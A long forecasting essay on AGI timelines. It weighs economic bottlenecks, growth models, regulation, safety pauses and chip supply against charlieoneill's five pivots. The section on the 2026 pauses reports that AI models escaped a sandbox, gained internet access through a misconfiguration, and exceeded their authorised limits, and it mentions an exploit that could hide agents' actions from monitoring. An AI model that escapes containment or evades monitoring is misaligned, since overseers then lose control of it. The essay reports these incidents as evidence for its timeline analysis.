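If AI can do half of all work cheaply and reliably, the other half could still hold economic growth to something like its usual pace. Short-timeline forecasters instead expect partial automation to speed up the automation of the rest, as capital moves to the remaining physical bottlenecks and large numbers of AI engineers design better robots, batteries and power plants. Long-timeline forecasters expect little acceleration until almost every bottleneck is gone.

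The bottleneck argument goes back to what economists call Baumol's cost disease. William Baumol and William Bowen gave the example of a string quartet playing Schubert, which needs as many musicians as it ever did. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay in factories, where productivity has risen, or they would find other work. Concerts therefore get more expensive relative to factory goods. Ramani and Wang describe the same pattern across the US economy, where televisions and food became cheaper while health care and education took a growing share of income. As spending shifts towards work where productivity doesn't rise, progress elsewhere adds less and less to total output.

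### An economy in two halves

How tight the bottleneck is depends on the elasticity of substitution, here between the products of different kinds of work. For an economy with two equal halves, the formula that combined research labour with compute becomes

output = [½ × A^ρ + ½ × B^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where A and B are the outputs of the two halves relative to today, and ρ is 1 − 1/elasticity. Suppose AI makes A 1,000 times as large while B stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, so the average in the brackets is 0.5005 and total output rises to 1/0.5005, slightly less than double. At an elasticity of exactly 1, output is the square root of A × B, and it rises about 32-fold.

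| Elasticity | Total output | Share of spending that goes to the improved half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3x | under 0.001% |
| 0.5 | just under 2x | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 4.5x | 5% |
| 1 | 32x | 50% |
| 2 | 266x | 97% |

The last column shows Baumol's disease. At an elasticity of 0.5, the half of the work that AI improved shrinks from 50% of spending to 0.1%, and making it another 1,000 times as productive would add almost nothing to output.

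Published estimates are mostly below 1. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the US economy, and *Cheaper AI, More Informality* (2026) cites 0.5 to 0.7. However, these figures measure how easily firms replace workers with traditional machines, and nobody has measured the equivalent for AI. They may also be too high for this purpose, because firms hand over whole tasks to machines when machines get cheaper, which makes labour look easier to replace than the tasks are.

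### Half of the tasks, once before

charlieoneill credits Ramani and Wang with the claim that electricity and the internet each raised some sectors' productivity a thousandfold but added less than a percentage point to growth per head. Their essay contains no such figures. The Stanford economist Charles Jones makes the historical case with better numbers, which Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises. (The blog's author is managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay.) US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, and growth still didn't speed up.

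The inventions may have contributed a lot, because the economy may have needed all of them just to keep growing at 2%. A preliminary draft by Jones and Tonetti, *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), supports this. They asked ChatGPT to list tasks that an industry had needed throughout the past 75 years or more, such as assembling engines, and then to estimate how far machines had taken over each one. For US private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. If machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, the US would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then.

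On this measure, the United States passed the halfway mark before 1975, and growth per head stayed near 2%. This is the most direct evidence I know of that automating half the work isn't enough by itself, but it's shaky.

Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic". If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the estimated advantage of machines over people in yearly productivity growth would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The rise from 33% to 81% also took 73 years, so it can't show what would happen if AI took over as much work in ten years.

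Estimates of how much AI will raise productivity growth differ widely. Jones and Tonetti cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who changed some of his empirical choices and got 0.7. Inside companies, large gains at one task already lead to smaller gains in the final product. Anthropic's staff thought AI made them 12 times as productive, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast.

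Employment is harder to interpret. Ramani and Wang point out that jobs in investment services increased although software had taken over many of the tasks. Radiology job postings reached a record in 2021 despite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. Bottlenecks could explain both, since people become more valuable at the tasks machines can't do. But these cases predate today's AI agents, which may leave people with much less to do.

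### How much half would add

Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI did a fixed part of the economy's work with infinite productivity:

gain in output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where s is that part's share of GDP and σ is the elasticity. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so at an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer. For cognitive work they assume a share of one third, which is half of everything paid to labour. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, automating all of it raises GDP by 18%. (Conversable Economist gives 19% and describes this as replacing half of all inputs, but half of all inputs would yield 35%.)

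The gain is this small partly because the calculation assumes that workers and machines freed by automation don't move to other tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu let them move to the remaining tasks, which changes the exponent to 1 / (1 − σ). If AI does 90% of tasks and the elasticity σ is 0.5, output rises 100-fold if they move and tenfold if they don't.

The table applies both formulas to an economy in which AI takes over half of the work. The last column gives the longest this automation could take and still produce, on its own, the 6% annual growth in charlieoneill's fourth bet.

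| Elasticity | Do freed workers move? | Total gain in output | Longest transition that gives 6% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | 1.3x | 5 years |
| 0.3 | Yes | 2.7x | 17 years |
| 0.5 | No | 2x | 12 years |
| 0.5 | Yes | 4x | 24 years |

Automating half the work can therefore be enough for a couple of decades of spectacular growth, even with tight bottlenecks, provided that displaced workers move into the other half. A programmer can't become an electrician overnight but might within a few years, so the rows that assume this movement are more realistic for slow transitions than for fast ones.

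Infinite productivity is a generous assumption while chips are scarce. The world had roughly 19 to 27 million H100-equivalents in August 2026. If each did the work of one human brain, as Erdil's estimates suggest, together they could replace at most a sixth of the 165 million people in the US labour force.

### Why the last tasks matter most

If workers can move freely between tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, output quadruples each time the share of work that needs people halves, whether from 100% to 50% or from 10% to 5%. If AI took over one percentage point of all tasks every year, growth would therefore be modest for decades and then extremely fast. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that bottlenecks mostly postpone explosive growth, which they define as world output growing more than 30% a year, as long as full automation is possible. They say explosive growth could be prevented if a quarter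 of tasks still needed people and the elasticity were a third. Output would then rise only eightfold, which counts as explosive only if it happens within about eight years.

Full automation also removes the limit on the number of workers, because companies can build more of them. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that giving each such worker the computing power of a human brain would cost about $15,000. In a simple growth model with no new technology, an economy with these workers grows by more than 30% a year if it invests at least 20% of its output, as Western countries often have. But if the brain performs ten times as much computation as Erdil and Besiroglu assumed, which some estimates suggest, the economy would have to invest everything it produces to grow that fast. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots.

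The economists who stress bottlenecks don't dispute that full automation is a special case. An earlier model by Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones allowed for explosive growth if AI took over the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti extend that work with a simulation, run at two speeds, in which automation yields more ideas, which in turn speed up automation.

- If machines keep improving as they have across US private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be on the old trend. Whether people remain essential for 3% of tasks forever makes no visible difference for 75 years.
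- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

The fast version starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the long-run average, so it was too optimistic about the first half of this decade. It may still underestimate later growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the grounds that automation will happen earlier than Jones imagines.

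Jones and Tonetti's numbers give this objection some force. The share of tasks that still needed people shrank by about 1.7% a year between 1950 and 2023, and their fast version starts at 4%. If AI automated half of the remaining human tasks within ten years, the share would shrink by almost 7% a year. That is well outside the two versions they describe as extremes, and it is roughly what short-timeline forecasters expect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) also mentions a recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. So the speed of automation matters at least as much as whether it has passed 50%.

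### Can AI clear the bottlenecks itself?

charlieoneill reports two replies from the short-timeline side. One is that GDP can change its make-up, with more and more of its value in digital goods, so that physical bottlenecks stop mattering. This gets the effect of cheapness backwards. At any elasticity below 1, people spend a smaller share of their income on whatever AI makes abundant. The reply works only if digital goods are good substitutes for physical ones, and few people would accept a virtual kitchen in place of a real one. Entirely new kinds of work don't clearly help either, since some of them may need people.

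The reply about AI engineers is better, because the list of bottlenecks isn't fixed. Robots that could wire a house would remove a large bottleneck. But research has physical steps too, and Jones and Tonetti's simulation already includes AI that speeds up research. Even in its fast version, the economy takes about 40 years to automate the bottlenecks. Ramani and Wang add that housing, energy, transport and health care make up more than a third of US GDP, and that social and political barriers often keep those sectors from using technology that already exists.

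*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's model, the most detailed on the optimistic side. The model links spending on chips to the share of tasks that AI can do, that share to output, and output back to spending on chips. Its default elasticity is about 0.6. On the default settings, according to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it exceeds 30% a year when AI has automated between 50% and 70% of them.

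That would make half roughly enough, but the model is weak evidence on this question. Its tasks differ only in how much computing power they require, so it has no category for physical work, which is what the two sides disagree about. It also assumes that a single planner with perfect foresight decides how much to invest. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* says investment in computing power may exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times its level at the time, but competing companies that can't see the future might never spend that much. On the other hand, the model leaves out any help AI gives to technology outside AI, which could make its growth rates too low.

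### The date of AGI and the date of a boom

If AGI means a capability, this pivot hardly affects its date. Suppose partial automation doubled the size of the economy overnight and spending on training compute doubled with it. That would add 0.3 orders of magnitude to effective compute, and the reference calculation's gap of 4 would close about three months sooner. Even if compute otherwise grew only 1.4-fold a year, the gain would be six months. (Bottlenecks inside AI research matter much more for this date, but they belong to the pivot on self-improving software.)

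A forecaster could accept the shortest timelines for AI capability and still expect ordinary growth statistics into the 2050s. Growth passes 6% by 2030 in the fast version of Jones and Tonetti's model and is still at 2.5% in 2075 in the slow one. That gap of more than 45 years comes partly from bottlenecks and partly from how fast machines improve. Erdil and Besiroglu are far more optimistic about growth, but their slowest plausible case still allows 30 to 40 years between AI's first noticeable effect on the economy and full automation.

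Definitions that combine capability with cost fall in between. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, require AI that does nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They point out that neither an expensive superhuman AGI nor a cheap one with uneven abilities would qualify. Their estimate therefore doesn't contradict a forecast of AGI in a laboratory by 2030.

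Slow growth also shouldn't reassure anyone who worries that AGI could be dangerous. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the harm forward, since an attacker needs to break only one link. An AI that excelled at hacking could damage the financial system long before AI made anyone much richer.

### The fourth bet

The short-timeline side wins the fourth bet if any G7 country has three straight years of 6% growth in real GDP per head before general-purpose manipulation robots are common. charlieoneill gives no end date and doesn't say how many robots would be "common", so the sceptics could wait for decades without winning.

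Growth is still near its old trend in 2026, so the earliest plausible run is 2027 to 2029, and official figures for 2029 will come out in early 2030. That is too late for the bet to help anyone decide whether AGI will arrive between 2026 and 2029, the range the post's rule gives for optimistic answers. On Jones and Tonetti's fast path, the first qualifying run would be roughly 2030 to 2032.

The threshold isn't a good test of the theory either. Three years of 6% growth add up to 19%, about as much as Jones and Tonetti's formula gives for automating all cognitive work. If companies needed ten years to put an AI that could do this work to use, and displaced workers stayed idle, AI would add less than 2% a year, and the short-timeline side could lose even though AGI existed. The short-timeline side would also lose if AI engineers quickly designed good robots and the robots spread before the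 third year of fast growth, although this would confirm its story.

### Signs that would come earlier

Sustained annual US growth above 3% per person would already break with the historical record that Ramani and Wang start from. One good year would mean little, because economies often rebound after a recession. Erdil and Besiroglu avoid this problem by comparing output with its previous peak, and the same rule would improve the bet.

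Financial markets could react sooner. If investors expected AI to make everyone much richer, long-term real interest rates should rise, because people who expect to be rich have less reason to save. Ramani and Wang cite work from 2023 that found low real rates even on 50-year debt. But a rise now could also come from heavy borrowing by governments or for data centres.

Spending on services that AI has already made much cheaper, such as translation and routine programming, would provide evidence on the elasticity of demand. If the price of these services falls by 90% and customers buy more than ten times as much, total spending on them rises and the elasticity is above 1. If spending falls, their share of the economy is shrinking, as it did for software and television. Statistical agencies could publish prices and quantities for a few dozen such services every quarter.

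Tracking the people who used to do this work would also help. Tax records could show whether they move into construction, care and other jobs that AI can't do, or leave the labour force. In an economy that has automated half its work, this alone would change output by a factor of two.

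## Regulation, safety pauses and supply limits

The trends used so far describe AI companies that are trying to go as fast as they can. charlieoneill's fifth pivot covers three things that could slow them down: laws, pauses that companies impose on themselves for safety, and shortages of things such as memory chips and grid connections. A law can bind every developer in a country, a company's pause binds only that company, and a shortage slows everybody, whether or not they worry about safety. A forecaster could expect a long delay from one of these and none from another, so each needs its own estimate of the delay in months.

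### How much delay a pause causes

A pause usually delays AGI by less than its own length. Suppose the largest training run stops growing for two years while algorithms keep improving threefold a year. Algorithms alone then close 0.95 of the 4 orders of magnitude in the reference calculation. The other 3.05 take 2.6 years at the normal rate, so the crossing takes 4.6 years instead of 3.4. The two-year stop costs about 1.2 years, because compute supplies only 59% of the growth in effective compute. In general,

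delay = length of the pause × share of progress that the pause stops

| What the pause stops | Delay from 6 weeks | From 6 months | From 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 3.6 weeks | 3.6 months | 1.2 years |
| The same, after AI has doubled algorithmic progress | 2.5 weeks | 2.5 months | 10 months |
| Growth in compute and all algorithmic progress | 6 weeks | 6 months | 2 years |
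| Large training runs only, with a return to the old trend afterwards | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |

The last row applies if companies keep building data centres during the pause. When it ends, they can start the next run at the size it would have had without the pause, and they lose only what engineers would have learned from the skipped runs. This assumption is optimistic for a two-year pause but fairly realistic for a six-week one. The third row fits the view of Whitfill and colleagues that algorithmic progress depends on growing compute. It also fits a pause that stops research altogether.

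### What the laws require

None of the main AI laws limits how fast a company may train more capable models. The EU AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Complying takes staff time but does not limit model size. The EU has postponed the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment, until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

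California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mowshowitz doubts that these requirements change much. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a different one as its real policy. He also doesn't see how a legislator could write a risk-report requirement that a reluctant company couldn't game.

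The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Mother Jones describes the rules for independent auditing as still taking shape in state laws, in Congress and in agreements with the White House.

A stricter measure may follow. In August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that there was no formal agreement to slow down, but that a White House plan to vet frontier models before their wide release could have much the same effect. Vetting would mainly affect products, because a company waiting for approval could still use the new model for its own research and train the next one. It would therefore delay the economic effects of AI more than it would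 delay AGI as a capability.

So far, regulation has caused almost no delay. Existing law may even hinder a slowdown, since competitors who agree to go slower could be accused of running a cartel. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

### A legal speed limit

Dario Amodei now wants a law that would slow AI development directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a federal bill with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and limits on the pace of the most capable models.

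The speed limit, the most specific of these, would require a company that had trained a much stronger model to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, with limited exceptions for safety work. According to UA.News, a regulator could extend the wait considerably. Anthropic has begun a 14-day version on its own, which Amodei compares to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

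The time lost by waiting depends on how much better the new model is at research. Suppose the old model makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it 1.7 times as fast. Working with the old model for 90 days then loses 90 × (1 − 1.5/1.7), or about 11 days. The 14-day version loses less than two days. If a new model raised the factor from 1.7 to 3, however, the 90-day wait would lose 39 days. The rule therefore slows progress only a little while AI is a modest help, and a lot once each model greatly speeds up work on the next, as intended. It would matter most in the software-only acceleration described under the second pivot. In the example with an r of 2, if each doubling of research required a new model, a wait of two to three months would stop the doubling times from shrinking towards zero.

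Under the fifth element, the law could either cap the compute that companies use to make AI more capable or forbid them to train or deploy models beyond a given level of capability without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second option and leaves the thresholds to a regulator.

The reference calculation supports that preference. In his first essay on the subject, in September, Amodei had called for slowing down enough to gain an extra year or two. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, training compute would have to stop growing for 1.7 years to delay AGI by one year, and for 3.4 years to delay it by two. A cap on compute delays AGI less as AI gets better at improving algorithms. If AI has already doubled the rate of algorithmic progress, even a permanent freeze on compute would delay AGI by only 1.8 years, from 2.4 years away to 4.2.

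A few hours after Amodei's proposal, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Unlike a compute cap, a perplexity threshold would also capture progress from better algorithms. But it could miss gains from later training, which can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity in different ways. OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits, whereas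 Amodei's gives a regulator the power to block a release.

### The pauses of 2026

charlieoneill cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as plans for voluntary pauses. The first has since become weaker. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

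Both companies nevertheless paused some of their training later in the year. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had stopped first, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. For two weeks, the company suspended the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

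In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use of these models resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found several ways out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the remedy, which includes moving this training offline. If working offline slows research, the resulting delay could eventually exceed the 11 days lost to the pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds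 of agents' actions from monitoring.

Anthropic's pause is longer and didn't follow an accident. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay that gives the delay as at least six weeks from November. Anthropic is using the time to protect the model's weights (the learned values that a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment. It has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than a hundred other employees. Smaller research projects have continued, and Amodei expects them to make up for part of the delay but far from all of it. By the arithmetic above, six weeks without growth in compute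 would delay AGI by zero to six weeks, or by 3.6 weeks if algorithms keep improving at the same pace.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. In October, Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors. After the shares were listed, the same delay appeared in an essay about responsible leadership, while new products kept coming out on schedule. The post's author still believes the delay is real, since a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences. That seems right to me, though I am less sure how long the delay is.

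### Why a pause can't outlast the lead

These delays hold back one company at a time, but the date of AGI depends on whichever company gets there first. If the leader pauses alone, it can delay AGI by no more than its lead, because a competitor then overtakes it. According to Amodei, leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If that is right, one company acting alone could delay AGI by a few months at most, and the leading US companies acting together could delay it by perhaps a year.

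A joint US pause might gain somewhat more than that, because catching up is easier than leading. Chinese developers would reach the level at which US developers paused after 6 to 12 months, but they would then have to continue with fewer chips and no newer American models to learn from.

According to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though agreement could be hard to reach.

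The AI Futures Project thinks a year of slowdown would be far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years. Since the US lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks a slowdown this long probably requires an international agreement. He wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

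Lifland's plan is the only one of these that could delay AGI by a decade. Every country with enough chips would have to take part, and the plan would have to restrict research on algorithms as well as large training runs. The US and China have so far agreed only to a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue about superintelligence, which fall far short of what the plan requires.

### Memory, chips and electricity

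Supply limits can slow AI development without any agreement between rivals. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and, since November, its interim chief executive, says demand for its chips still exceeds supply, according to Tom's Hardware. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan because its newest model was using so much computing power. When chips are this scarce, companies that use more of them to serve customers have fewer left for training.

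Memory is now one of the tightest parts of the supply chain. Without large amounts of very fast memory beside it, an AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Nvidia has promised to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $279 billion one quarter earlier and $119 billion two quarters earlier. It attributes the latest rise mainly to long-term contracts for memory.

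Nvidia's sales forecast makes these commitments look less like a sign of an imminent slowdown. The company's revenue should be about $424 billion in the fiscal year that ends in January, and it expects 75% more the following year, or about $740 billion. At its expected gross margin of 72% to 73%, the products sold that following year will cost between $200 billion and $208 billion to make. Its purchase commitments for that year are $203 billion. The match is partly luck, because Nvidia buys some parts well before it sells the finished product, but it suggests that the company has already reserved most of what it needs for another year of fast growth.

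Nvidia's contracts don't create more memory in the short run, though, and smaller buyers may get less of it. The shortage also raises prices, so a given budget buys fewer chips. If Nvidia charged 10% more for the same performance, a 75% rise in spending would buy only 59% more computing power.

Shortages have probably caused only a small delay so far. If they explain why growth in the world's AI computing power has slowed from threefold to 2.5-fold a year, and training compute slowed by the same proportion, they delay progress by about 25 days a year. The delay could be longer, because growth might have sped up without shortages. A severe shortage that held growth in training compute to 2.5-fold for one year, instead of fivefold, would delay progress by three months. The limits on chip factories expected from around 2029 would add about three to ten years if they applied the whole way to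 AGI. Unlike regulation and safety pauses, supply limits could push AGI towards the 2040s without anybody deciding to slow down.

Delays caused by limited electricity supply are harder to estimate in months. Before a utility connects a large data centre, it has to check whether its lines and power plants can carry the extra load, and it may need to build new ones. Developers often apply in several places for a single project, which makes the connection queue look longer than real demand. Others avoid part of the wait by generating power on site. Construction can therefore be fast even when the queue is long, so the queue's length is a poor measure of how much computing power is lost to electricity limits.

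Export controls on chips mainly slow China. They do little to delay AGI if an American company is going to build it first, and they may leave more chips for American buyers. Their larger effect is to lengthen the US lead, which gives American companies more time to pause without losing it. Amodei therefore combines his call for a slower pace with support for three bills to tighten chip controls, which Mowshowitz lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

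### Would governments clear the way?

People who expect AGI soon reply that governments will remove these limits once they see AI as decisive for national power, as the US did for the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. charlieoneill cites the special economic zones in *AI 2027*, where training continues at full speed while regulators fall behind.

There is a fair amount of evidence for this in law. Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, on the same day he signed the voluntary accord. In 2025, politicians tried to stop US states from regulating AI without passing federal rules to replace the state ones. The EU postponed its high-risk rules before they took full effect. Companies face the same pressure, and Anthropic weakened its own pledge to keep up with competitors.

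However, some evidence suggests that governments may still regulate AI despite the race. The White House plan to vet models, the incident channel with China and the state laws all appeared while the race was at its most intense. Economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, argues that business loses influence over an issue as it becomes politically important. Most of the public is wary of AI, and a serious accident could quickly lead to legislation.

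The Manhattan Project comparison is least convincing for supply, which could become the strongest limit on AI development. A government can shorten a permit process or pay for a power plant, but it can't order ASML to double its output of lithography machines within a year, and it would compete for the same memory as everyone else. A race to AGI could even make supply worse. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders warn that sanctions after a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would shut down most of the world's AI chip production, and they expect the risk of war to rise as AGI gets closer. Governments that race are therefore most likely to remove the limit that has slowed AI development the least so far.

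### What forecasters assume about the brakes

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are unusual in assigning a separate probability to each factor that could delay AGI. In 2023 they estimated the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 as the product of ten conditional probabilities, six of which concern supply or outside events.

| Condition for transformative AGI by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Human regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
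| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |

These six probabilities multiply to about 17%. The other four, which cover algorithms, learning speed, running costs and robots, multiply to 2.3%, and the product of all ten is the published 0.4%. Even if the six obstacles in the table had no effect, the estimate would be only 2.3%. The low estimate comes mainly from technical steps and from a strict definition of AGI that includes cheap robots, so it would be wrong to cite the paper as a forecast that regulation will stop AGI.

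Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' 30% risk from regulation also can't be applied directly to short-timeline forecasts, because they estimated it for AGI by 2043. A two-year halt in 2028 would hardly matter to a forecast for 2043, but it would ruin one for 2029. They expected the odds of regulation to "rise massively" as AGI came closer. Calls for regulation have multiplied, but they haven't yet produced a law that slows training.

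The AI Futures Project's headline 2027 medians assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so anyone who expects one would need a later date. If there is a 30% chance of a long halt that pushes the milestone well past the original median, the other 70% of cases have to supply the whole 50% needed for a median. The new median is therefore the 71st percentile of the original forecast (0.5 / 0.7). This moves the median by months for a forecaster with a narrow range, but could move it by many years for one who thinks AI could easily take decades even without a halt.

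This also makes the group's dates hard to compare with Erdil's. His extrapolation of revenue includes the effects of regulation and shortages on revenue, whereas the AI Futures dates are for a world without deliberate restraint. Some of the gap between the two camps comes from this difference.

### Scoring the fifth bet

charlieoneill offers two predictions here without saying which side each would favour. One is that, by January 2028, at least one of the top three laboratories will publicly delay a frontier model by six months or more for safety reasons. This would show a strong brake. The other is that waiting times for data-centre power in the US will fall below six months by 2027 while export controls stay as strict as in 2024, which would show a weak one. Both could come true.

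No safety delay had reached six months by the start of December 2026. The closest case is Mythos, a model that Amodei says Anthropic held back for four months for safety (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

| Case | What the company held back | Length | When it would reach six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos | Release | February to June 2026 | It ended after four |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Release planned for October 2026 | Shelved | April 2027, on the rule below |
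| Anthropic's next base model | Pretraining planned for November 2026 | At least six weeks | May 2027, if Anthropic extends the delay |
| OpenAI's most capable models | Training and internal use | 11 days | It ended after 11 days |

GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to classify. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. A shelved release should count as a delay, since abandoning a release for safety reasons is a stronger restraint than postponing it. But it should count only if OpenAI releases neither that model nor one at least as capable within six months of the planned date. If OpenAI released a better model in January, customers would have waited only three months, even if the original never came out. OpenAI would also have to confirm the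 safety reason itself, because the bet requires a public delay.

The second prediction looks doubtful even without an agreed figure for the power backlog. The US tightened its rules on exporting Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and relaxed them later that year, so export controls haven't stayed at their 2024 level. In its current forecast, Nvidia assumes no data-centre compute revenue from China, though China's preference for domestic chips may be part of the reason. As for the backlog, charlieoneill doesn't specify whether it means the wait for a grid connection, the wait for a finished building or the amount of capacity on order.

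A six-month delay to a release is also a poor measure of how far away AGI is. The company can keep using the withheld model for its own research, in which case progress continues. Anthropic's 14-day rule, by contrast, restricts internal research without changing the release date. Even a complete six-month stop by every leading laboratory would delay AGI by no more than six months, so winning this bet would hardly justify moving a median forecast from 2029 to the 2040s.

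It would be better to count the weeks per year in which the leading companies' largest training runs were on hold for safety reasons. Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff employee-like access. Evaluators with such access could record each large run's planned start date in advance and publish the actual date later, which would answer the complaint that nobody can see the current pause. If Anthropic begins pretraining in January, its delay will have lasted a few weeks. UA.News, citing Yahoo Finance, reports that if Anthropic extends the delay, the effect on its products could become visible in the second half of 2027.

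Reporting duties alone wouldn't change the pace of AI development, so the legal change to watch for is Congress passing a waiting period or a capability threshold with a regulator to enforce it. Deliveries of memory and computing power would be a better indicator of supply than the size of Nvidia's commitments, which rise both when the company expects to sell more and when parts get scarcer.

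## How the five answers combine into a date

The rule in charlieoneill's post treats the pivots as five yes-or-no questions and counts the answers. There are 32 possible combinations of answers, few enough to check them all.

| Optimistic answers | Combinations | Median under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 6 | 2026 to 2029 |
| 3 | 10 | Both 2026 to 2029 and after 2040 |
| 0, 1 or 2 | 16 | After 2040 |

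The ten combinations in the middle row have three optimistic and two pessimistic answers, so both halves of the rule apply, and they give dates more than a decade apart. The chance of getting one of these combinations is 31% whether you give each optimistic answer a 50% or a 70% chance.

The post could avoid the contradiction by requiring four optimistic answers for the early date or three pessimistic ones for the late date, but it gives no reason to prefer either change. Its softer wording avoids the contradiction only by being vague, since someone whose median is in the 2040s can still find the late 2020s "credible". No version of the rule puts a median in the 2030s.

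Counting also requires every question to have an optimistic and a pessimistic answer. The first pivot doesn't, because it is a choice of which curve to extrapolate. Hardware and algorithms aren't alternatives, since effective compute is the product of the two. Extrapolating revenue was the pessimistic choice in April 2025, when Erdil thought Nvidia's sales had stopped growing exponentially. Over the past year the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI grew 5.6-fold, faster than training compute, so the same choice can now lead to an early date.

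The first pivot also overlaps with the third. A forecaster who trusts only revenue and expects revenue per chip to stay flat has a single doubt about AI's earnings, but under the rule it counts as two pessimistic answers, which is enough to move the median past 2040.

### When one answer changes another

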